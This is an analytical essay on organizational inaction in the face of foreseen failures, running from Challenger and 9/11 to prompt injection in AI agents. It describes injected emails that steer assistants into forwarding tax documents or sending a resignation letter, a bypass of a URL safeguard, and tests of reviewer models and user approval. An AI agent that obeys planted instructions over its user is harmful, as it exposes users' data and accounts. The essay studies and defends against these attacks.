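# Why organizations fail to act on widely anticipated AI failures

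## What an anticipated failure is, and the explanations for inaction

A widely anticipated failure is a harmful event whose cause credible people described, in specific terms and before it did serious harm, to an organization that could have done something about it. Sociologists and management scholars have studied such failures in engineering, finance and public administration since the 1970s. Artificial intelligence (AI) has added its own over the past decade, including prompt injection, an attack in which a language model follows instructions that someone has planted in text it was only meant to read. Scholars disagree about why organizations do so little about failures they can see coming, and the older literature offers several explanations that are hard to reconcile.

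An anticipated failure differs from both an unforeseen failure and a vague worry. Nobody described the mechanism of an unforeseen failure in advance, so there was no description to act on. A vague worry, such as "AI could get out of hand", doesn't identify which part an engineer should change, and almost any later accident will seem to confirm it.

The more detail a description of a disaster includes, the fewer people can be said to have anticipated it. The useful level of detail is the one that makes a repair possible. *Hurricane Katrina as a Predictable Surprise* (Irons, 2006) found that the US Army Corps of Engineers had known since the early 1980s that New Orleans's levees could breach, and that local, state and federal agencies all knew a strong storm could push water over the top. After Katrina flooded the city in 2005, Louisiana's governor nevertheless said that no one had predicted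 the levees would fail in the manner they did. The Corps did not need to know when a storm would come in order to strengthen the levees.

### Predictable surprises

The best-known account of such events is the 2004 book *Predictable Surprises*, by the management scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins. They define a predictable surprise as a harmful event that catches an organization unprepared even though its leaders had the information they needed to expect it. Bazerman's *Climate Change as a Predictable Surprise* (2006) adds that there is little doubt a large disaster is coming, and that only details such as when and where are uncertain. Taken strictly, this condition excludes many tail risks, which are harms that are unlikely in any given period but severe if they happen.

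Irons draws four traits from the book. Leaders know that a problem exists and will not solve itself. Members of the organization can see the problem getting worse. Fixing it costs a lot now and brings no immediate benefit. People also tend to leave a working arrangement alone, and a minority that profits from it resists change.

Prevention, on this account, takes three steps. Leaders have to recognize the threat, prioritize it over other demands on money and attention, and mobilize people and resources against it. Failure at any one step is enough to allow the disaster. The first two steps can be hard to tell apart. In Harvard Gazette's *Missed opportunities* (2014), Bazerman says that as an expert witness in a court case, he took six weeks to realize that pressure on him to alter his testimony might amount to witness tampering. He said the answer to whether such a lapse is a failure to notice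 or a failure to act is often "somewhere in the middle."

Bazerman and Watkins's main example is US airline security before September 11, 2001. In April 2000, Dillingham (2000, *Aviation Security*) testified to a Senate subcommittee for the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. He reported that airport screeners had missed 13% of the dangerous objects that government testers carried through checkpoints in 1978, and 20% in 1987. Later results were confidential, but he said they were not improving and in some cases were getting worse. Staff turnover at 19 large airports averaged 126% a year. Many screeners started at $6 an hour or less, and fast-food restaurants in the same terminals commonly paid more. Congress had ordered the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in 1996 to certify the screening companies, but the regulation was two years late. Dillingham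 also warned that the absence of a recent major incident "could breed an attitude of complacency."

Bazerman adds that the government knew hijackers had tried in 1994 to crash an Air France jet into the Eiffel Tower. He places the failure at a different stage under each president. The Clinton administration recognized the threat, since a commission under Vice President Gore had reported on it, but gave it too little priority, and the Bush administration then failed to recognize it. He writes that sealing every cockpit door would have cost about $1 billion and would have prevented the attacks.

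The warnings matched the attacks less closely than this suggests. GAO's auditors had been measuring whether guns and bombs got through checkpoints, whereas a sealed cockpit door is meant to stop a hijacker who is already aboard. Nine days after the attacks, Dillingham conceded in GAO's *Aviation Security* (2001) testimony that the weaknesses could have an impact "far more devastating than previously imagined." Officials knew that security had gaps but had not grasped how much harm those gaps could allow, and the priority a threat receives depends heavily on the harm expected from it.

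### Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the two solid rocket boosters, letting hot gas escape. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* traces the flaw back nine years.

In 1977 the contractor, Morton Thiokol, pressurized a booster case with water to about one and a half times its firing pressure. The designers had expected pressure to squeeze the joint shut, but it opened by as much as 52 thousandths of an inch, which loosened the grip on the O-rings. Thiokol did not think this would cause significant problems, but engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center did. One of them, Leon Ray, wrote that October that leaving the design unchanged was "unacceptable." In January 1978 he drafted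 a memo, which his branch chief signed, warning of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure." A second memo followed a year later. The Commission found no reply to the branch chief, and Thiokol apparently never received copies of the memos.

The shuttle began flying in April 1981. Hot gas eroded an O-ring on its second flight, that November, and nobody reported the damage at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. In December 1982 Marshall reclassified the joint that the O-ring sealed as a part without a backup, whose failure could destroy the vehicle, but the flights continued. As the damage grew, NASA and Thiokol raised the amount they would accept. Thiokol stated that the condition was "not desirable but is acceptable." In 1985, after a secondary O-ring had eroded too, Marshall's booster manager placed a formal constraint on further launches and then waived it six times in a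 row.

In her 1996 book on the Challenger launch decision, the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, the process by which a departure from a safety standard comes to seem acceptable because nothing bad has followed yet. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, engineers kept patching the joint, the shuttle kept returning, and the risk came to look tolerable. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan writes that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'" and that analysis of the damage and repeated successful missions had convinced managers it was safe to fly.

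Her other concept is structural secrecy, the way an organization's divisions and reporting lines keep warnings from the people who could act on them, without anyone hiding anything. The standard example is the evening before the launch. Forecasters expected about 26°F at launch time, and Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F. Their own managers reversed that advice during a teleconference with Marshall. Marshall's shuttle project manager, Stanley Reinartz, later confirmed that he had decided not to take the issue to the next level. The two senior officials above him therefore approved the launch without knowing about the advice, the constraint or the six waivers. The flight's readiness paperwork was several inches thick but did not mention the O-ring problem. The Rogers Commission concluded that it was "highly unlikely" the decision-makers would have launched if they had known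 all the facts.

That conclusion applies only to the top of the hierarchy. The Marshall managers on the call knew the history, had the engineers' charts, and still turned down a delay. Better reporting might have saved the crew, but poor reporting cannot explain why informed people were comfortable launching. Explaining that requires something like Vaughan's first concept. Her account is also kinder to the managers than the official one. *Power to Explore*, NASA's history of the Marshall center, summarizes the Commission's view that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and so failed to prevent "a predictable accident." Columbia Magazine, by contrast, notes that the engineers did not have enough data to persuade the managers that launching was unsafe. After falling foam led to the loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, Vaughan wrote most of the chapter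 on the accident's history in the investigators' report, and NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) applies both of her concepts to the two disasters.

The British sociologist Barry Turner had outlined the general pattern earlier, in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He argued that disasters incubate for years while small signs of trouble accumulate. Nobody recognizes these signs as a warning, because they conflict with what the organization believes or because each person has only part of the information. The O-ring problem also incubated for years, but NASA and Thiokol recognized many of the signs, studied the damage, and were reassured by what they found. This difference from Turner's pattern matters for AI companies, which also monitor their products closely.

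### The same literature, applied to AI

In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to AI. The title adapts *Unsafe at Any Speed*, Ralph Nader's 1965 attack on the car industry; AUC, or "area under the curve," is a common measure of model performance. They argue that people knew about the hazards before the great technological disasters, but that social, political and economic pressures kept them from acting. They see no reason to think AI is exempt, and they list six lessons that its developers have yet to learn.

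| Unlearned lesson | Earlier disasters | Counterpart in AI, according to Kroll and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Poor perception of risk | Challenger, Three Mile Island | Developers treat benchmark scores as safety |
| Incentives | Boeing 737 MAX | Targets reward releases and growth; safety reviewers have no veto |
| Permanent rush | Chernobyl, the submarine USS Scorpion | Talk of an "AI race"; companies ship trial versions as infrastructure |
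| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank, Facebook | Companies sideline research on harms or send it through lawyers and publicists |
| Safe parts mistaken for a safe system | Chernobyl | Filters and guard models take the place of governing the whole system |
| Kicking the can | Uber's fatal crash of 2018, Air France 447 | "Human in the loop" moves liability to users and contractors |

The Silicon Valley Bank case is the most informative of these about warnings. The bank's risk staff ran a stress test and found that a rise in interest rates would hurt its bond portfolio. They responded by changing the model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, after rates had risen, the bank sold bonds at a loss and depositors rushed to withdraw their money.

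Kroll and colleagues are wary of remedies that a company can install and then forget. Experiments on team decisions have found that an appointed devil's advocate has little effect when colleagues see the dissent as a procedural exercise. Critics need protected channels, standing and power over the decision. Above all, permission to raise a concern achieves little unless the organization has agreed beforehand to treat that concern as decisive. Their example is the "error budget" used by teams that keep large websites running, which is an amount of downtime that executives accept in advance. Once a service has used it up, new launches wait. Executives can override the rule, but doing so is deliberately difficult and requires a written review. The arrangement holds because downtime hurts the company. Where safety conflicts with a company's interests, they think outside constraints, such as regulation,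 are needed.

Most of the cases Kroll and colleagues use are disasters, so their argument cannot show how often rush or bad incentives lead to one. They give examples of similar problems in AI but do not measure how common these are. They also decline to discuss "existential risk," the possibility that AI could cause human extinction, because they think it distracts from systems already in use, although the mechanisms they describe do not require excluding it.

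The security researcher Johann Rehberger makes a narrower version of the case, writing that organizations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*).

### Five explanations

Bazerman warns that people asked to explain an event tend to settle on a single cause, and that fixing one cause leaves the others to get worse. More than one of the explanations below can be true at once. Choosing between them still matters in practice, because each implies a different remedy and an organization that picks the wrong one will waste its money.

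Psychologists attribute inaction to biased judgment. People are more optimistic about their own prospects than the evidence warrants, discount the future too steeply and neglect dangers they have never seen. They also give more weight to harm caused by acting than to harm caused by not acting. In one study that Bazerman describes, many participants would not give children a vaccine that would kill a few, even though the disease would kill more. These biases work against a safety fix because its drawbacks are visible today, while nobody has yet seen the harm it would prevent. The remedy is to train people to check their decisions for these errors, or to use exercises such as the premortem, in which a team assumes that its project has already failed and lists the reasons.

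A second school holds that the decision-maker never received the warning. Bazerman notes that before the attacks of September 2001, the FBI, the CIA, the FAA and others each held some of the relevant information, and no one person was responsible for preventing such an attack. People who take this view want reporting lines that bypass middle managers, legal protection for those who use them, and a named person with a duty to answer. The explanation is easy to test in principle, because if it is right, telling the person in charge should change the decision.

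Economists would expect no such change where the incentives are wrong. A well-informed, clear-headed executive may still refuse to pay for prevention if most of the loss would fall on other people (an externality). Airport screening again offers some evidence. US airlines had to provide the screening, and mostly hired contractors who paid near the minimum wage. Most of the five other countries that GAO examined gave the job to airports or the government. Screeners there earned more and stayed longer, and in a joint test one country's screeners found over twice as many objects as the Americans did. That is only one test, and those countries also trained their screeners more, so the support is weak. Bazerman adds that leaders are rarely rewarded for averting a disaster the public never knew was possible. The remedies are liability, regulation, or moving the responsibility to someone who will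 bear the loss. GAO asked Congress to consider the last of these after the attacks.

Sometimes there is no affordable fix. The FAA planned to keep screeners alert by projecting images of weapons onto their X-ray screens, but hardware and software problems set the system back by years and helped delay the certification rule, which relied on its data. Someone who believes this explanation will fund research and, until it succeeds, restrict the use of whatever is unsafe. An organization that cannot repair something may still be able to stop using it. Redesigning the shuttle's joint would have taken time and money, but grounding the fleet was possible on any day. The Rogers Commission found that management never recommended either.

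Finally, the decision may have been a reasonable bet that only looks foolish afterwards. Irons notes how readily officials dismiss their critics as Monday morning quarterbacks. The officials have a point, since laboratory studies have documented hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an event as more foreseeable once its outcome is known. *Predictable Surprises, by Bazerman and Watkins* (2005), an anonymous review of the book, defends the airlines. It calculates from the book's own figures that opposing new security measures made financial sense even at a 10% yearly chance of disaster, and argues that nobody in the industry could have foreseen a death toll equal to 41 typical planeloads. The review does not show its working. Its figure of nearly $50 billion for the damage also supports a case for the cheapest measure, sealed cockpit doors. At $1 billion, they would have repaid society if they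 lowered the chance of such an attack by two percentage points over their lifetime. A refusal that was a good bet needs no remedy. A dated record of who predicted what, and with what probability, helps because later judges can then also look at the refusals that turned out well.

### A worked example

Suppose a company knows of a security flaw that has a 1% chance each year of leading to a breach. A breach would cost $500 million, of which the company would bear $50 million and its customers and others the rest. Fixing the flaw would cost $2 million a year and remove the risk entirely.

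The company's expected loss is 1% of $50 million, or $0.5 million a year. Spending $2 million to avoid that loss isn't worthwhile for the company, so it declines, even though everyone involved is unbiased and well informed. Society's expected loss is 1% of $500 million, or $5 million a year, so the company ought to pay.

Fixing the flaw is worthwhile for society once the yearly chance of a breach passes 0.4% ($2 million divided by $500 million), but for the company only once it passes 4% ($2 million divided by $50 million). The company's interests conflict with society's when the chance is between those two figures. In this example, where the chance is 1%, a law that made the company liable for more than $200 million of the damage would remove the conflict, since 1% of $200 million is the $2 million price of the fix.

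A manager who makes this decision and stays in the post for three years saves $6 million and has about a 97% chance (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99) of leaving without a breach. Three years without a breach are almost no evidence that the flaw is harmless, because the chance would be only slightly higher, at 99.7%, if the true risk were ten times smaller, at 0.1% a year. The manager's successor may still take the clean record as proof that the flaw is harmless, which is how deviance becomes normal.

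Small changes to the example produce the other explanations. If a manager treats the 1% risk as zero, the problem is bias. If the estimate stays with an engineer who has no say over the budget, the problem is information. If the fix costs $8 million a year, it isn't worth the money even for society as a whole, and the right response is to look for a cheaper one. If the true risk is 0.2%, the company is right to refuse the fix, even if the breach then happens. In every case, an outsider reading the news after the breach would see only that someone gave a warning, the company did nothing, and $500 million was lost.

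Telling them apart takes four questions, which apply to any case, including the ones that ended well.

1. Who knew, and how specifically? A dated description of the mechanism counts for much more than a general fear, and it is the best protection against hindsight.
2. Did the warning reach someone able to stop? If it did, lost information cannot be the main explanation.
3. What would acting have cost? The answer should cover delay, restriction and withdrawal as well as a full repair.
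4. Who would bear the loss? The smaller the decision-maker's share, the less one needs bias to explain a refusal.

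## Prompt injection, a flaw named in 2022 and still in products in 2026

Companies that sell AI assistants know about prompt injection. Several have described the flaw publicly and in detail while releasing products that have it, so lost information cannot explain much of what they did. The remaining explanations are bias, incentives, the burden of fixing it, and the possibility that releasing the products was a reasonable risk. The disaster that one prominent critic has forecast for years has not clearly happened, so the case is also unfinished.

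### How a planted instruction works

A language model generates text by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, from all the text it has received so far. In an assistant, that text is a single sequence containing the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever the assistant has fetched for the task, such as emails or web pages.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which a user asks an assistant to summarize the main points of unread emails. One email, sent by an attacker, tells the assistant to ignore that request and forward the user's tax documents to an outside address. The user would want the assistant to report or skip this instruction, but the model receives it in the same form as the genuine request and may carry it out. If the assistant can search the mailbox and send messages,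 it could send the documents before the user reads any summary, and the attacker would need neither a password nor a bug in the mail program.

Web developers have solved a similar problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Developers prevent this by sending the command and the user's input separately, so that the database never interprets the input as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains that this solution doesn't work for language models because they have no separate channels for instructions and data, only a single text to continue.

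Developers can label the untrusted part of the text and train a model to give that part less authority. Both measures make attacks fail more often, but the model only learns a tendency to respect the label, and nothing in the software enforces it. In work that Willison summarized in June 2026, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models go by the style of a passage more than by its label. This makes defense harder, because the attacker chooses the wording. Rewording the attacks in the researchers' dataset to look less like the text a model expects in a trusted role, without changing their meaning, cut the average success rate from 61% to 10%.

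Whether anyone could build a model without the weakness is an open question. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, on Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan call the problem "unsolvable." They note that earlier fixes block particular attacks but leave an endless supply of others. But they also make a weaker claim, which is probably the right one, that nobody knows whether a model that takes commands and untrusted text through the same channel could be immune.

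The damage an attack can do depends on what the model can read and do. Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out in a single agent (a model that carries out tasks using tools such as a browser or email). In the email example, an assistant that could not search the mailbox would have nothing worth stealing. If it read only mail from the user's colleagues, the stranger's instruction would never reach it. If it could not send anything, the documents would not leave the mailbox, although the summary might still be wrong.

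Meta has turned this into a "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of the three properties in any session that runs without human approval. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) covers a talk by Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, who called such rules helpful but incomplete. He said that researchers had already made attacks work with only two of the properties present. An agent can do harm without sending any data anywhere, for example by deleting a user's files on a stranger's instructions.

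### Four years of warnings

Simon Willison, a co-creator of the web framework Django, coined the term "prompt injection," according to Lenny's Newsletter's *An AI state of the union*. He described the attack on his blog in September 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The company Preamble also described it as a critical vulnerability in OpenAI's model GPT-3. Applications at the time mostly produced text, so an attack usually led to a bad answer. Fogel argued in 2026 that the same flaw had become more dangerous because an agent can turn one planted sentence into a chain of actions.

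In December 2025 a government agency and a leading vendor said within two weeks of each other that the flaw might be permanent. David C wrote for the agency on December 8 that prompt injection attacks "may never be totally mitigated," whereas developers can prevent SQL injection. He noted that security researchers first described SQL injection in the 1990s, but the attacks peaked around 2010, by which time many websites depended on SQL databases and few had protected them. It took a decade of data leaks to bring in better defaults. He warned that a similar wave of breaches may follow if developers now build language models into most applications without designing for prompt injection.

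On December 22, two months after launching Atlas, a web browser with a built-in agent, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and that it expected to work on the problem for years. It had trained a model to attack the Atlas agent, letting the model test each attack in a simulator and revise it. In one demonstration, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter. OpenAI then retrained the agent against the new attacks and updated it for all users.

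David C and OpenAI agree about the flaw but disagree about how to respond to it. OpenAI thinks that finding and patching attacks quickly will make them steadily harder and more expensive. David C thinks developers should assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage in advance. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs" (large language models).

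Security agencies then extended this advice to agents in general. On April 30, 2026, the US National Security Agency announced joint guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the UK (NSA, 2026). *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) tells organizations to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and never to give an agent broad access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. In one of its examples, an agent that monitors email follows instructions in a phishing message and downloads malware. The guidance also suggests that organizations thinking of automating a tedious process consider whether they need the process at all.

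In early August 2026, OWASP (2026), a non-profit that publishes widely used rankings of software risks, released a new list of the top ten risks for applications built on language models. Prompt injection ranked first, as it had in the two earlier editions. Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that prompt injection would not have made the list if OWASP had ranked the risks by recorded incidents alone.

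These warnings easily meet the standard of naming a mechanism an engineer could act on. They are much vaguer about how often attacks will succeed outside a laboratory and how much those attacks will cost, which a company also needs to know when deciding whether to release a product.

### What companies released

Companies quickly released browser agents anyway, including OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's extension for Chrome. Fortune (2025) reported within days of Atlas's launch that users were demonstrating prompt injections against it. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's head of security, pointed to systems for detecting attacks quickly, a feature that lets the agent browse without the user's logins, and another that is meant to keep the user watching while the agent is on a sensitive site.

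Office assistants followed. Anthropic released Claude Cowork, a general-purpose agent for office work, in January 2026, and by May Microsoft had Copilot Cowork. That same month, Google announced Gemini Spark, a personal agent that connects to a user's Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Docs. Programmers had adopted agents even earlier. OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through their messaging apps, collected over 114,000 endorsements on the code-sharing site GitHub in its first two months. Researchers kept finding ways to make such products leak private data, and vendors fixed only some of the flaws.

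Not all of these companies relied on the model to protect itself. Google said that Spark would run each task in a fresh, isolated virtual machine, keep the user's passwords away from the agent, and route traffic through a gateway that enforces rules against data loss. Still, much of a personal agent's value comes from reading its user's mail and files, which is hard to reconcile with the agencies' advice to keep agents away from anything sensitive.

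OpenAI's safety tips for Atlas users show the same difficulty. The company advises against broad requests such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed," because they make it easier for planted text to steer the agent. It recommends giving the agent specific tasks, keeping it logged out where possible, and checking every confirmation request carefully. The advice is reasonable, but it leaves customers with much of the security work and asks them to avoid the kind of request that saves them the most effort.

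In December 2025 Johann Rehberger argued that the industry was normalizing deviance, in an essay that Willison has called his favorite recent writing on AI security. Rehberger says software should treat a model's output as untrusted and check it before acting on it. He thinks companies give up these checks through a series of "temporary" shortcuts, until people forget why the safeguards existed. Competition to automate and to be first also encourages companies to drop them. He finds it telling that vendors promote agents while warning customers that the agents might compromise their computers.

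The argument fits users well. Willison admits that he runs coding agents with far too much access, and that each time his computer comes to no harm he concludes "oh, it's fine." Figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that many others also give agents too much access. Claude Code, the firm's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point switched these requests off entirely or told the program to stop asking about system commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks off. Nearly half of command-line users had written their own rules to allow certain commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

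This explanation fits the vendors less well. A company that trains a model to attack its own product and publishes the results has not mistaken a lack of attacks for security. People can misjudge a hazard they study closely, as NASA's engineers did with the O-rings, but applying the explanation to a vendor would call for evidence that it dropped a safeguard because nothing had gone wrong. The public record mostly shows vendors that knew about the risk, reduced it somewhat and decided that the rest was acceptable. Vendors could also behave this way because of their incentives or because they made a reasonable bet.

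### The price of a fix

Even if nobody can make a model immune to prompt injection, developers can restrict what it can do. David C recommends safeguards made of ordinary software, which applies a rule the same way however persuasive the planted text is. He quotes a simple rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have only the privileges of the party whose text it is processing. An assistant reading a stranger's email could then summarize the message but not search the mailbox or forward anything.

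But many useful tasks involve acting on what outsiders write. A user who says "pay the plumber's invoice" wants the assistant to take an amount and an account number from a stranger's email and send the money. Under a strict version of the rule, the assistant would have to hand the job back to the user.

David C describes work by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), at Google and ETH Zurich, as one of the first major publications on solving prompt injection through design. Their system, CaMeL, divides the work between two models. The first receives only the user's request and turns it into a short program, such as "find the latest invoice from the plumber, extract the amount, pay it." The second reads the untrusted email and extracts the values the program needs, but it has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any step that would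 break a security policy, such as sending a private file to an unknown address. Text planted in the email might still corrupt the invoice amount, but it cannot add a new step to the program.

This gives much firmer protection than training does, but it has drawbacks. Somebody has to write the policies. The first model has to plan before anything has been read, so a request like "do whatever my accountant's email asks" either fails or goes back to the user for approval. This design also makes it hard to build the kind of agent the vendors have been selling, which explores, revises its plans and follows up on what it finds.

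A smaller example is the tool that Anthropic's Claude chatbot uses to open web pages. It was designed to accept only addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. This was meant to stop planted text from making Claude send private details to an attacker's site inside a made-up address. In practice, the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened, and in July 2026 Willison reported that a researcher had got around the restriction. Anthropic closed the gap by removing the ability to follow those links, which made the tool safer but slightly worse at browsing.

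OpenAI began rolling out its own restriction, Lockdown Mode, in June 2026. It limits the outgoing network requests that could carry private data to an attacker, which removes one part of the trifecta. OpenAI says planted instructions can still reach the model and distort its answers. Willison approved of the mode because its limits do not depend on a model's judgment, but he also inferred that ChatGPT's ordinary settings do not reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data. Stuckey said the mode was "not meant for everyone" and reduced functionality somewhat, which he considered worthwhile for people whose work or data put them at higher risk.

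Lockdown Mode weakens the explanation that vendors had no affordable fix. They have no complete fix, but OpenAI built a partial one and offered it even to users who pay nothing, so cost to the company was evidently not what kept it from being the default. The obstacle was the loss of usefulness. A vendor that restricts its agent by default immediately loses customers to less cautious rivals, whereas if it leaves the agent unrestricted and an attack succeeds, the customer bears the harm, such as exposed tax documents. Schneier and Raghavan describe the choice as a trilemma in which an agent can have only two of speed, intelligence and security.

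Stuckey may still be right about most people. Someone who asks ChatGPT for recipes has little to steal and would gain nothing from the restriction. Neither OpenAI nor its critics have estimated how often attacks on ordinary users succeed and what those users lose, so the question remains unsettled.

### What failed attacks can show

The vendors' best argument is that their models have become much harder to attack. Willison (2026), in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant*, describes a public challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval gave an OpenClaw assistant a secret and invited strangers to extract it by email. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6, with written rules against revealing passwords or running commands based on the contents of an email. Nobody extracted the secret in some 6,000 attempts. Willison thinks the labs' training against injection is working,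 but he still would not build a system in which one successful attack could do irreversible damage, since a more skilled attacker might get through.

In the summer of 2026, Trajectory Labs ran a more controlled test, commissioned by Anthropic, of the company's "auto mode" for Claude Code. In this mode, a separate model reviews each action and blocks those it classes as risky, so the user no longer has to approve them one by one. Trajectory wrote 72 scenarios, which Anthropic did not see, in which planted text was meant to cause harm such as data theft or financial fraud. It ran each scenario ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

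OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on the same scenarios. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time in the comparable mode of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 19.03% of the time with full access and no reviewer. OpenAI updated its reviewer shortly before Anthropic published, so the lower figure may be out of date. Anthropic mentions only in passing that attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average with auto mode switched off and no other safeguard in place. In this test, nearly all of the protection came from the models themselves rather than from auto mode.

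How much does zero in 720 prove? Suppose that each attack has the same probability *p* of succeeding and that the attempts are independent. The chance of seeing no successes at all is then (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 720 times. To find the highest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^720 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 0.4%.

Dividing three by the number of attempts is a quick way to get nearly the same answer. So the test rules out, at 95% confidence, a true success rate above about 0.4%, or one in 240, but not a lower rate. At a rate of 0.4%, an attacker who sent one planted message to 1,000 assistants could expect it to work on about four.

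The attempts weren't independent either, because ten runs of one scenario resemble each other more than ten different scenarios do. If all ten runs always came out the same way, the test would contain only 72 separate observations, and the upper limit would rise to about 4%. The correct limit is presumably somewhere between that and the figure for fully independent attempts. By the same arithmetic, Irarrázaval's 6,000 failed attempts would put the limit at 0.05%, although many of his 2,000 volunteers probably tried similar things and few can have been experts.

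Both limits also apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory optimized its scenarios against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not among those tested, whereas a real attacker can practice on the current one. Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, gives some idea of how much persistence helps an attacker. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to find ones that auto mode's reviewer would miss. The reviewer missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Anthropic cautions that these attacks were deliberately extreme and that the 7% does not describe normal use.

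Willison wanted more independent confirmation before he believed that Anthropic had solved the problem. By the end of August, he had reported that Rehberger had found an attack on auto mode that Rehberger said worked 80% of the time. A reader pointed out that the attack did not rely on the model following planted instructions, so it was not strictly prompt injection. In October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

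The 720 failed attempts are still useful evidence. Rehberger's complaint is about companies that take comfort from an absence of attacks, which means little if nobody has tried. Hundreds of serious attempts that failed are better evidence than a quiet year, and a lower success rate means criminals need more attempts for each success. Whether the rate is low enough depends on what the agent can reach. A one-in-a-thousand failure rate may be tolerable for an agent confined to a sandbox, a computing environment that keeps it away from other systems, but it's hard to defend for an agent that can empty a bank account.

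### Asking the user

Vendors have usually handled the remaining risk by asking the user to approve important actions. Meta's rule of two and OpenAI's advice to Atlas users both depend on this approval. To test how well approval works, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission request with one for a plainly dangerous command.

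Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. Auto mode blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused six that it did not block. Combining the two would have stopped 943 commands, barely more than auto mode alone, and let 110 through. Testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

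Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, since auto mode lets its agent work longer without interruption. The testers worked in a set-up made for the study and had no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, but people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. Claude Code's real users approve 97% of permission requests, though they reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval. Plans come up occasionally and take some thought, whereas a busy programmer may see dozens or hundreds of permission requests in a day.

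Even if the true refusal rate is two or three times higher than in the study, asking the user for approval is a weak defense against a planted instruction. It does mean that a user has clicked to approve the action before the vendor's product does damage. Kroll and colleagues had this kind of arrangement in mind when they wrote that a "human in the loop" can move liability onto users.

### The disaster that has not come

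In January 2026, Willison predicted that coding agents would have their "Challenger disaster" within the year, meaning a headline-grabbing attack made possible by normalized deviance (*LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, 2026). He wrote that he makes the same prediction every six months and "every six months it doesn't happen."

It had not happened by May, when he named Gemini Spark as a candidate for the disaster "that we still haven't seen." In August, after Anthropic published its tests, he wrote that he would dearly like his forecast to be wrong at the end of the year. His posts on prompt injection up to mid-September 2026 describe many vulnerabilities but no event on the scale he predicted. No such attack was publicly known as of early December, with less than four weeks left in the forecast period.

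Two events came closer than the rest. By early March, an attacker had exploited a prompt injection flaw at Cline, which makes a coding agent, and published a tampered version of its software. This was a near miss, because the attacker could have caused serious harm but, by luck, only installed OpenClaw on the computers of people who downloaded that version. Around the start of June, hackers took over high-profile Instagram accounts through Meta's AI support bot. The harm was real, but Willison thought the episode hardly counted as prompt injection, because the hackers had simply asked the bot for access, which Meta had authorized it to grant.

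OWASP says the low number of incidents understates the danger because security teams "fight injection hard," so few clean cases reach a public database. This may well be true, but the count would also be low if the danger were small, or if criminals still found ordinary phishing easier. OWASP's ranking can't settle the matter, since it reflects what practitioners worry about. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, tracks AI incidents separately from hazards, which are situations that could plausibly lead to an incident. It filed the Atlas problem as a hazard in *OpenAI Admits Ongoing Security Risks from Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic AI* (2025) because nobody had reported any specific harm.

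The years in which Willison's forecast did not come true count against his sense of timing. Anyone who repeats a forecast every six months will eventually be right if the event happens at all, so a fair score has to include the misses. Those years are weaker evidence about future risk, because for most of the period since 2022 a successful injection could do little more than spoil an answer. Agents with access to people's mail, files and logins have been in wide use for only a year or two. David C's comparison with SQL injection supports this, since that flaw took more than a decade to go from first description to its peak.

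## Security reports that AI vendors left open

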